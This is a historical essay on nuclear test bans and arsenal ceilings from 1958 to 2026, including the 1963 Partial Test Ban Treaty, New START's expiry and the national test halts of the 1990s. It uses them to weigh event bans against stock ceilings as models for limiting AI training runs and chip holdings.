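# Nuclear Test Bans and Arsenal Limits: Which Lasted, and What That Suggests for Limits on AI

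## Two kinds of nuclear limit and what it means for one to last

Since the 1950s, states with nuclear weapons have restricted them in two main ways. Some agreements ban nuclear test explosions, and others cap the number of weapons a state may keep or keep ready to fire.

The ban on nuclear tests has outlasted the caps on arsenals, even though the caps had the stronger legal standing. President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 24 September 1996, but thirty years later it has yet to take effect, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. None of the five long-established nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) has openly exploded a nuclear device since that year. Most of the treaties on US and Soviet, later Russian, arsenals did take effect, and three of them,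 the first in 1988, allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. None is still in force. New START, the last, expired on 5 February 2026, and Daryl Kimball reports no negotiations under way to replace it in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The US, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

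The word "openly" matters here because the US government accuses Russia and China of very small secret tests, which both deny, as Lederer reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations and that no state was openly violating the ban. The test halt has lasted, but it is under strain. Kimball also called President Donald Trump's threat to resume US testing an unprecedented challenge to the ban.

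### Tests, warheads and launchers

A nuclear test is an explosion of a nuclear device that its designers set off to measure what it does. Ordinary explosives squeeze plutonium or uranium until the material sustains a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes, on average, more than one other to split. The yield is the energy released, measured in tons or kilotons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

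Designers test to find out whether a new design works, to check that an old or altered one still does, and to see what blast and radiation do to equipment. States with advanced weapons programmes can maintain their arsenals without tests, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) points out, while a less advanced state would struggle to create an entirely new weapon without testing it. A ban therefore restricts a newcomer more than it restricts the United States, which carried out more than half of the 2,000-odd explosions before 1996.

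The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions but does not define the term. The five long-established nuclear powers all take it to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, a reading known as the zero-yield standard. Laboratory experiments that shock nuclear material without causing such a reaction remain legal.

Limits on arsenals use different terms. A warhead is the part of a weapon that holds the nuclear explosive. It is deployed when it is on a missile that is ready for use, and non-deployed when it is in storage. A launcher is what the missile is fired from, such as an underground silo, a truck, or a tube in a submarine. "Strategic" weapons are, roughly, those with the range to reach the other side's homeland.

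Satellites can photograph launchers because they are large, but warheads are hidden under the nose of a missile, so negotiators had to agree on how to count them. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes two solutions. START I, the treaty of 1991, assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads and multiplied that by the number of missiles. New START used the actual number on each missile, and inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and count its warheads, which were covered to protect their design. The rule for bombers was cruder, with each counted as one warhead because both countries normally keep bomber weapons in storage, although a heavy bomber can carry 16 to 20. Neither treaty limited warheads that had been removed from their missiles. A country could therefore comply with the limit and still own a large reserve that it could upload, meaning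 put back on missiles and bombers that had spare capacity.

### Event bans and stock ceilings

An event ban forbids an act, such as exploding a nuclear device. A stock ceiling limits how much of something a party may hold, such as warheads or missiles. A single explosion breaks a test ban, and other countries may well detect it with seismometers. A stock ceiling requires continuous restraint. Even one warhead over the limit is a breach, and because seismometers can't detect it, whoever checks compliance has to know the party's total.

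Event bans can also include numerical limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 forbade underground tests above 150 kilotons, so an observer who detected a Soviet test still had to work out how big it was. According to Michael Krepon's account in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty was still stuck in the US Senate in the Reagan years, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. A ban on all explosions avoids arguments over whether a test exceeded the limit, but it creates another about explosions too small to detect.

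### From signature to expiry

A state that signs a treaty has usually not yet agreed to be bound by it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes signature as expressing willingness to continue the treaty-making process. Signature also obliges the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it when it enters into force.

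Each treaty sets its own condition for taking effect. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, the 1967 protocol on refugees needed any six states to join, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed any sixty. The CTBT needs 44 particular states, which its Annex 2 names because they had nuclear technology when the treaty was negotiated. It takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies, so any one of them can hold it up indefinitely.

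Nine states are keeping the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) from entering into force. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that prepares for the treaty's entry into force, counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in July 2026. The most recent ratification was Tonga's (*Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, 2026). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in force. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The US Senate voted against the treaty by 51 to 48 in 1999. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

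Calling the CTBT an unratified treaty is therefore slightly imprecise. Most states have ratified it, and signatories that have not ratified it still have a duty of good faith unless they renounce the aim of joining. That duty may have helped discourage testing. The CTBTO records tests on only ten occasions since 1996, all by states that had not signed (India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea since then).

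Treaties also end in different ways. A party can withdraw by giving notice. The CTBT would require six months' notice, according to the Peace and Health Blog (2026), and New START required three. Both let a party withdraw if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. A treaty can also expire on an end date set in its text. New START had a term of ten years and could be extended once by up to five, while the CTBT has unlimited duration. The difference matters most when governments are barely speaking, because a treaty with an end date then lapses unless the parties act, whereas a government that wants to leave an open-ended treaty must decide to do so, state a reason and accept some embarrassment.

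A moratorium is a declared halt with no treaty in force behind it, and a state can end it at will. Because the CTBT is not in force, the great powers' present restraint rests on moratoria and on the duty that comes with signing the treaty.

### Three layers of durability

A limit's legal status can differ from how the parties behave, so asking only whether it lasted is too coarse. Durability means how long a limit survives, and it has three layers: legal force (whether a binding rule is in effect), behaviour (whether the parties do what the limit requires), and verification (whether they can check on one another).

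New START lost its verification years before it lost its legal force. The treaty held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and also limited missiles, bombers and launchers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In early 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia and then the United States stopped the regular exchange of data. Successive State Department reports, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending the legal obligation. Days later Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits as long as it saw the United States doing the same, according to AP's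 *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (2026).

This explains why people disagree about when New START ended. The Finnish research institute FIIA considers it to have effectively ended in 2023, when Russia stopped taking part in verification. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026) dates the end of its "life cycle" to 5 February 2026. Both dates are defensible because they refer to different layers.

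The CTBT has never entered into force, but not testing has been the norm for thirty years, and the treaty's verification system is partly in place. Over 90 per cent of the 337 planned facilities of its International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of seismic, sound and radioactivity sensors, are running, and they detected all of North Korea's declared tests. However, inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

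### The main instruments, 1958 to 2026

| Instrument | Kind of limit | Parties | Legal status | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Event ban: all tests | US, UK, USSR | Declarations only | USSR resumed testing, September 1961 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Event ban: tests in the air, in space and under water | US, UK, USSR; later over 100 others | In force since October 1963 | None |
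| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Stock ceiling: strategic missile launchers | US, USSR | In force October 1972 | Expired October 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Stock ceiling: missile defences | US, USSR (later Russia) | In force October 1972 | US withdrew, June 2002 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Event ban: underground tests above 150 kilotons | US, USSR (later Russia) | In force since December 1990 | None |
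| SALT II, 1979 | Stock ceiling: strategic missiles and bombers | US, USSR | Never in force | US exceeded a limit, November 1986 |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | Event ban: all tests | USSR alone | Declaration only | USSR resumed testing, February 1987 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Mixed: no ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and no flight tests of them | US, USSR (later Russia and other successors) | In force June 1988 | US withdrew, August 2019 |
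| START I, 1991 | Stock ceiling: strategic warheads and launchers | US, USSR (later Russia and other successors) | In force December 1994 | Expired December 2009 |
| National test halts, from 1990 to 1996 | Event ban: all tests | Russia, UK, US, France, China, each separately | No treaty in force | None openly ended |
| CTBT, 1996 | Event ban: all nuclear explosions | 188 signatories | Not in force | None |
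| SORT, 2002 | Stock ceiling: deployed strategic warheads | US, Russia | In force June 2003 | New START replaced it, February 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | Stock ceiling: deployed strategic warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers | US, Russia | In force February 2011 | Expired February 2026 |

A test ban has survived while arsenal ceilings have ended, but the full record is more mixed. Two other test bans failed quickly. The 1958 moratorium lasted less than three years, and the Soviet moratorium of 1985 lasted about eighteen months. The INF Treaty, which also ended, fits neither category well because it both set the permitted stock of a whole class of missile at zero and banned flight-testing.

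States also kept to some ceilings for years without a binding treaty. SALT I expired in 1977, SALT II never entered into force, and START I entered into force only at the end of 1994, so there was no binding ceiling on strategic missiles and bombers for some seventeen years. For about half of that time, Washington and Moscow broadly kept to the SALT numbers anyway. The Federation of American Scientists is therefore not strictly correct that February 2026 was the first time since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on strategic nuclear weapons.

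The ABM Treaty was in force for nearly thirty years and the INF Treaty for thirty-one, about as long as the great powers' halt in testing has held so far. START I and New START each ran for fifteen years, which was START I's full initial term and the longest term New START allowed. These two treaties ended because their parties did not renew them, not because the limits broke down, so it is a mistake to call them failures. Still, the longest-lasting agreement is an event ban, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which has been in force for more than sixty years.

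### The same choice for AI

Governments that wanted to limit the most powerful AI systems could also choose between forbidding an act and capping a stock. An AI model is made in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model to fit large amounts of data. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. An event ban would forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP, much as the 1974 treaty forbade underground tests above 150 kilotons. A stock ceiling would limit how many AI chips, the specialised processors that do this arithmetic, a country or company may hold. Chips differ in speed, so the ceiling would need a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, which compares each chip's speed with that of one H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Larger runs need more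 chips or more time. An H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a number format common in training, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, at 40 per cent of that peak, would occupy some 29,000 of them for 100 days. The nuclear record offers evidence about which rule would be more likely to last, but only by analogy, because AI chips, unlike warheads, earn their owners money while in use.

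## The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and the 1963 ban on tests above ground

The first ban on nuclear tests, a moratorium that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in late 1958, collapsed in September 1961. The three countries signed the second, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, in 1963, and none of them has tested in the air, in space or under water since.

### Fallout becomes a public matter

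On 1 March 1954, local time, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 8 megatons (equivalent to 8 million tons of TNT), but it yielded 15, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified US documents (Burr and Montford, 2003). Military analysts found that the fallout, the radioactive debris that drops from the cloud, made about 5,000 square miles hazardous to life. It also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One crew member died, and radiation certainly contributed to his death.

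Big explosions also threw debris so high that it came down all over the world. Parents worried most about the strontium-90 in the debris, a radioactive substance that behaves chemically like calcium. Rain carries it to the soil, plants take it up, cows eat the plants, children drink the milk, and the strontium ends up in their bones and teeth. Milk supplied about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet, according to the booklet *Baby Tooth Survey* by the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other citizens in St Louis.

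In December 1958 the committee began asking families for their children's milk teeth. It collected 320,000, of which about 100,000 were never used, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that the average St Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. That famous figure cannot have influenced the 1963 treaty, because children born that year did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. The survey's director, Louise Reiss, published the first results in 1961, covering children born in the early 1950s.

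The US Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested the bombs, denied that fallout was harming anyone. Most people's doses were small, but a great many people received them. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, counts 543 atmospheric tests and ranks them as the largest man-made source of radiation exposure for the world's population. A US government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

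Scientists and parents organised against the tests. In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban, signed by more than 9,000 scientists. On 1 November 1961 a new group, Women Strike for Peace, held demonstrations across the United States. Its organisers put the turnout at 50,000 women in 60 cities.

President Dwight Eisenhower was already considering a test moratorium in May 1954, when he told his National Security Council, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." The Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon opposed a moratorium, and he did not overrule them until 1958.

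### The moratorium, 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. Eisenhower's scientific advisers thought a halt would suit the United States, which they expected to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year. That summer Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year, starting when treaty talks opened on 31 October.

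All three countries hurried to test before the deadline. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, a tally from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists 116 tests worldwide in 1958, more than twice the 1957 figure. The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after the talks opened, as Eisenhower complained in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). The United States still observed its halt, and no country tested in 1959.

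The talks stalled over inspection, and the American pledge was running out. Time's *The Atom* reported that the governor of New York, Nelson Rockefeller, had argued on television that the country should resume testing, perhaps underground, to avoid falling behind. Eisenhower took a middle course. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), issued on 29 December, let the moratorium expire two days later. From January 1960, the United States was free to test and had promised only to announce any resumption in advance.

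France had never joined the moratorium. It exploded its first device on 13 February 1960 and two more that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025). The Soviet government later listed the tests by France, a US ally, among its reasons for resuming its own, but it waited eighteen months after the first French test, so they look more like a pretext than a cause.

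In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests and temporarily halted those too. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit where the leaders were to settle the remaining points collapsed.

Pressure to resume testing grew on both sides in 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin. A panel of scientists told President John Kennedy that there was no urgent technical need to test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, disagreed strongly. In early August Kennedy told his National Security Council that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon", though he worried about the reaction at the United Nations. He did not have to decide whether to resume first, because the Soviet Union announced on 31 August that it would resume and exploded a bomb the next day. It blamed "the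 international situation being created by imperialist countries" in a statement quoted in Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023).

### Fifty-nine tests and the problem of secret preparation

The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests that autumn by Fedchenko's count, all but one of them above ground. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005), which draws mainly on Russian publications, gives a combined yield of 86.2 megatons for the 24 atmospheric tests on that Arctic archipelago. Tests elsewhere added very little, so the total was probably about 87 megatons. *Fallout from USSR 1961 Nuclear Tests*, an early American assessment, put the total at 120 megatons. More than half of the energy came from a single bomb on 30 October. Its official yield was 50 megatons, though Khalturin and colleagues consider 58 more reliable.

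A series on that scale takes months to prepare. Khalturin and colleagues found that during the moratorium, between November 1958 and August 1961, the Soviet military built a large test area on Novaya Zemlya specifically for explosions of around 100 megatons. This supports Kennedy's complaint in his broadcast of 2 March 1962, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, that the Soviet Union had been preparing in secret while its diplomats negotiated.

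American sensors picked up the first Soviet explosion almost at once, so poor detection was not why the moratorium failed. But by then the Soviet Union had a long series of tests ready, and the United States did not. Kennedy wanted his first test to be bigger than the first Soviet one, which was at least 100 kilotons, but his officials could arrange only an underground test of 2.6 kilotons, on 15 September. American tests in the atmosphere did not resume until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones.

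The preparations broke no promise, since the moratorium covered only explosions, and Eisenhower had said openly that American weapons research would continue. Kennedy objected that a country that stops testing in good faith loses its readiness. He argued that good scientists will not spend years preparing an experiment that may never happen, and that large laboratories cannot stay on standby indefinitely in case another country breaks an agreement. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

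Later events partly contradict him. After 1963 the United States kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and a dedicated staff ready to resume atmospheric testing, under a programme called Safeguard C. It lasted until 1993 and cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion, Burr and Montford report. Staying ready was easier than it would have been in 1960, because underground tests kept the weapons scientists busy.

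### Why the treaty left out underground tests

Instruments outside the country responsible can detect an explosion in the air by its sound waves and drifting debris. An underground explosion leaves mainly a seismic signal, which can resemble that of a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

Two technical arguments hardened its position. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced that far more earthquakes would be indistinguishable from explosions than the Geneva experts had assumed. They were wrong because air force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the analysts' work was so secret that the mistake went undiscovered for years. The second argument was about decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches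 the surrounding rock as seismic waves. Eisenhower heard that decoupling could in theory make a 100-kiloton bomb look like half a kiloton. Several advisers doubted that anyone could dig a large enough cavity. Even a 10-kiloton test would have needed one of about a million cubic metres.

The two sides then haggled over the number of inspections. In 1960 the United States asked for about 20 a year and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the United States was asking for eight to ten, and Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but Moscow would not go above three. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the inspectors spies. He had some grounds for suspicion, as Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get qualified observers into a closed country. Khrushchev also had a weakness to hide, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have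 discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

Verification was only half of the reason the treaty left out underground tests. The American military did not want to stop testing at all, and Kennedy could not expect the Senate to approve a treaty that the Joint Chiefs opposed. He won them over by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003). The treaty thus suited people who disagreed about much else, because Khrushchev avoided inspections, the Joint Chiefs kept their tests, and the public was spared most of the fallout.

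Khrushchev accepted the idea in a speech on 2 July 1963, and negotiators in Moscow then took ten days to finish the text. The hardest point was withdrawal. The Americans wanted to be able to leave if China began testing, but the Soviet foreign minister refused to have nuclear explosions mentioned in the clause. They settled on "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject, the phrase that later arms treaties copied. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October.

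### Testing before and after

Fedchenko's figures for all countries show how the treaty changed testing:

| Year | In the air or under water | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 1958 | 101 | 15 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 59 | 12 | 71 |
| 1962 | 117 | 61 | 178 |
| 1963 | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| 1964 | 1 | 59 | 60 |
| 1965 | 1 | 57 | 58 |
| 1966 | 9 | 67 | 76 |

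The world averaged 36 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and 65 a year from 1964 to 1971. By that measure the treaty did not slow testing, and Kimball and Boese conclude that it merely drove American and Soviet weapons development underground. Their conclusion slightly understates the treaty's effect on the Soviet Union, which had carried out only two underground tests before the treaty and went from 79 tests in 1962 to an average of about 17 a year from 1964 to 1971. The total explosive yield also fell sharply. At Novaya Zemlya, atmospheric tests released about 240 megatons in six years, and underground tests released roughly 25 megatons over the next 27 years.

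Kimball and Boese also argue that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban, because it removed the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. The timing is consistent with this, since the three governments went on testing underground for almost three decades and did not sign a complete ban until 1996. But Kimball and Boese offer no polling evidence, and there are other possible explanations. The Cuban missile crisis had passed, relations between Washington and Moscow had improved, and the Vietnam War soon gave American protesters a more urgent cause. The dispute over inspections would have obstructed a complete ban whatever the public thought. Opposition to testing also didn't depend entirely on fallout in the air, since protesters returned to the test sites in the 1980s. Ending most of the fallout probably removed the argument against testing that had reached the most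 people, so the remaining opposition came mainly from those who cared about the arms race itself.

### Why one ban held

The 1963 treaty has now lasted more than twenty times as long as the moratorium, though both superpowers violated it. It forbids underground tests that spread debris beyond the testing country's borders, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), radioactive gas and dust from the superpowers' tests sometimes crossed borders, and a "gentlemen's agreement" kept each from criticising the other in public over this. France and China never signed the treaty, and together they carried out another 69 atmospheric tests, the last in 1980.

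The 1963 treaty probably lasted longer than the moratorium partly because it was binding. After 1963 a government that wanted to test in the air had to give notice and justify itself, whereas in 1961 the Soviet Union gave a day's warning. But the treaty also restricted much less. The moratorium stopped weapons development that depended on explosions, when designers still had a great deal to learn from them. By Kennedy's account, more than half of the Soviet tests in 1961 were aimed at developing new weapons. The treaty let that work continue underground, and each side could check the other's compliance without inspectors. The major powers' present test halts have lasted far longer than the moratorium did, with no treaty in force, so the lack of a treaty cannot by itself explain why the moratorium failed.

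## How the major powers stopped testing, 1985 to 1999

The next attempt to stop all tests came in 1985, when the Soviet Union halted its own and asked the United States to do the same. The United States refused, and the Soviet halt lasted about a year and a half. A second round of national halts began in the early 1990s, and by the summer of 1996 all five long-established nuclear powers had stopped testing.

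### The Soviet moratorium of 1985

Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in March 1985, announced on 29 July that his country would stop testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing. The halt was to last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. He extended it several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study of unilateral arms control. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the first American test of that year.

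Officials under President Ronald Reagan remembered the Soviet return to testing in 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again". Some also believed that the Soviet Union had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before the halt. The United States was in the middle of a large programme of new missiles and bombers, while the Soviet programme had slowed, so a joint halt would have held the Americans back more. Some officials suspected that Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence. Bidgood and Revill found some support for this in a 1986 Soviet paper, which described how test limits could slow American work on beam weapons.

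The public argument was largely about verification. Gorbachev made a concession in December 1985, offering to admit American inspectors if Washington joined the halt, as Time reported. The White House answered by repeating its invitation to Soviet experts to measure an American test (Reagan Library, 1985). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, then arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers around the main test sites in both countries. Their work showed that nearby stations could detect a one-kiloton explosion even if it was decoupled, according to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban by a former Greenpeace campaigner (Johnson, 2009). Better verification could not have changed Reagan's mind, because he had concluded in December 1985 that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

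The moratorium revived talks on smaller steps. The two governments measured each other's tests in 1988, and in 1990 they ratified the 1974 treaty limiting tests to 150 kilotons.

### Kazakhstan and the last Soviet test

The main Soviet test site was near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, then a Soviet republic. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Group Seeks Total A-Test Ban*, the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov said that radioactive gas had escaped from two underground tests in February 1989 and hovered over a nearby town. He condemned the tests on television, and within days thousands of people rallied in Almaty, the republic's capital. According to Meduza's *Long live the test ban* (2024), he named the new anti-testing movement "Nevada", after the American test site, because he saw that the Soviet Union would never stop testing while the United States continued. The movement later became Nevada-Semipalatinsk.

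The Soviet government admitted that it had cancelled 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989 because of the movement's protests, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing*. The last explosion at Semipalatinsk was on 19 October 1989, and Kazakhstan closed the site in August 1991.

At first, though, the protests only moved Soviet testing to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic site, where four Greenpeace campaigners landed in October 1990 and measured high levels of radioactivity around old test shafts. The authorities arrested them and carried out a test that same month. It turned out to be the last Soviet test, but Gorbachev did not declare a new moratorium until 5 October 1991, after he had survived an attempted coup. The one-year halt was part of his reply to the large cuts in nuclear forces that President George H. W. Bush had announced the week before. Johnson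 reports that Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian Federation, extended the moratorium only after campaigners publicised a leaked memo of February 1992 showing that he was willing to resume testing.

### France and the American law of 1992

President François Mitterrand suspended French tests on 8 April 1992, which apparently surprised his own military, then preparing that year's series in the Pacific. Green candidates had just won almost 15 per cent of the vote in regional elections. Mitterrand warned that France would have to look after its defence if the other powers were stubborn, so he may have expected a short pause that would do him little harm.

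The French halt helped Senators Mark Hatfield and James Exon win support for an American moratorium. With the Senate majority leader, George Mitchell, they proposed an amendment that the Senate passed on 3 August 1992 by 68 to 26. Seventeen Republicans voted for it against Bush's wishes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. The sponsors attached it to a spending bill that also paid for the Supercollider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that Bush wanted funded in an election year. He signed the bill on 2 October but called its limits on testing "highly objectionable".

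The law stopped all tests for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 before the end of September 1996, at most five a year: three to try out new safety devices, one to check reliability and one for Britain, which had no test site of its own and used Nevada. From October 1996 it banned all American tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Under the version the Senate first passed, only a test by a former Soviet state would have lifted the ban. The White House got the exception widened, hoping that China would trigger it. India's tests lifted the ban in 1998, but the United States still did not test, so its halt has since been a matter of policy rather than law.

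When the nine-month moratorium was nearly over, almost every agency in Bill Clinton's new administration wanted to carry out the 15 tests. Thomas Graham, the acting head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalls in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) that he opposed them. He argued that the tests had no real purpose because the armed forces did not want to buy the safety devices, which would have cost about $6 billion. He also warned that Russia and France would probably resume testing if the United States did. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, postponed the decision for two weeks to consult her experts, then brought two of them to tell the cabinet that the warheads would stay safe and reliable for at least ten years without tests. Clinton extended the moratorium on 3 July 1993, on condition that no other country tested.

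China tested three months later. Intelligence had given the cabinet a month's warning, and Graham expected a fight over whether to resume testing. But the defence secretary, Les Aspin, who had wanted the 15 tests in May, said that Americans should not let "some people in Beijing" set their policy. Everyone agreed, and the moratorium continued even though China's test had broken its condition. Graham was recalling, many years later, a debate that he had won. Johnson gives more credit to campaigners, who sent thousands of letters and published a poll in which 72 per cent of Americans favoured continuing the moratorium. Both say that O'Leary's change of side was important.

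### The bargain of 1995

Graham's main argument in 1993 had been about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises only the five long-established powers as nuclear-weapon states. Its other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Many of the other members saw a complete test ban as the measure of whether the five were sincere. The treaty's first term was only 25 years, an unusual weakness, so in 1995 its members had to decide how long to extend it.

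The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. Other members proposed renewable terms of 25 years or a single extension as short as ten years, which would have let them withhold renewal if disarmament stalled. They had already shown how much a test ban mattered to them at the 1990 review conference, which ended without a final document because Mexico insisted on a commitment to negotiate a ban and the United States refused.

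When the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April 1995, negotiators in Geneva had been working on a test ban for over a year. On 11 May the members made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. In the same package they called for a test ban treaty "no later than 1996" and for "utmost restraint" on testing until it took effect. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, considers the promise of a ban central to winning everyone's consent. A majority already favoured permanent extension and could have won a vote, so the promise probably did more to avoid a bitter split than to save the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

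The bargain gave the five powers a reason to stop testing even if they didn't trust one another. All of them benefited from a treaty that kept other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and a return to testing would give those countries grounds to say that the five had cheated. The bargain was a weak restraint at first. China tested on 15 May, four days after the decision, and a month later the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight tests in the Pacific. Iran's ambassador in Geneva said that the powers' desire for the extension had deterred testing better than their moratoria. But the bargain also set a deadline, and Chirac presented his tests as France's last before it signed the ban.

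### The French and Chinese finales

In July 1995 French commandos boarded a Greenpeace ship, the Rainbow Warrior, near the test site at Moruroa, and television stations around the world showed the pictures. Shoppers in Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan and Scandinavia boycotted French goods, and protesters poured French wine down drains. Johnson found that most people in France seemed less concerned about the tests than about the damage to wine producers and farmers. According to Graham's memoirs, Chirac asked an aide why nobody had told him that 1995 was the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima.

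The protests probably made the treaty stricter, though they did not prevent the series, which ended in January 1996 after six tests. The Pentagon had wanted the treaty to allow explosions of up to 500 tons. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported in early August 1995 that such small tests would do little to keep existing warheads safe. On 10 August France, under pressure to show good faith, told the Geneva conference that it would accept a ban on explosions of any size. Clinton did the same the next day. To win over the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories, he promised the laboratories long-term funding for research to replace tests. Britain followed in September, and China and Russia accepted the same wording in the spring of 1996. The final text uses wording proposed by Australia and forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion".

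China kept testing about twice a year throughout the negotiations. It conducted its last test on 29 July 1996, the day the final round of talks opened, and began its own moratorium the next day.

### What protest did, and what the end of the Cold War did

The evidence that protest stopped nuclear testing is strongest in Kazakhstan, where the government gave protest as its reason for cancelling tests. It is less clear elsewhere. The Western peace movements of the early 1980s were enormous, but they paid little attention to testing, and the United States kept testing under Reagan. Polls in Britain showed overwhelming support for a test ban, but in 1992 the British government still had at least three more tests planned, and it gave them up only because the United States had closed its Nevada test site.

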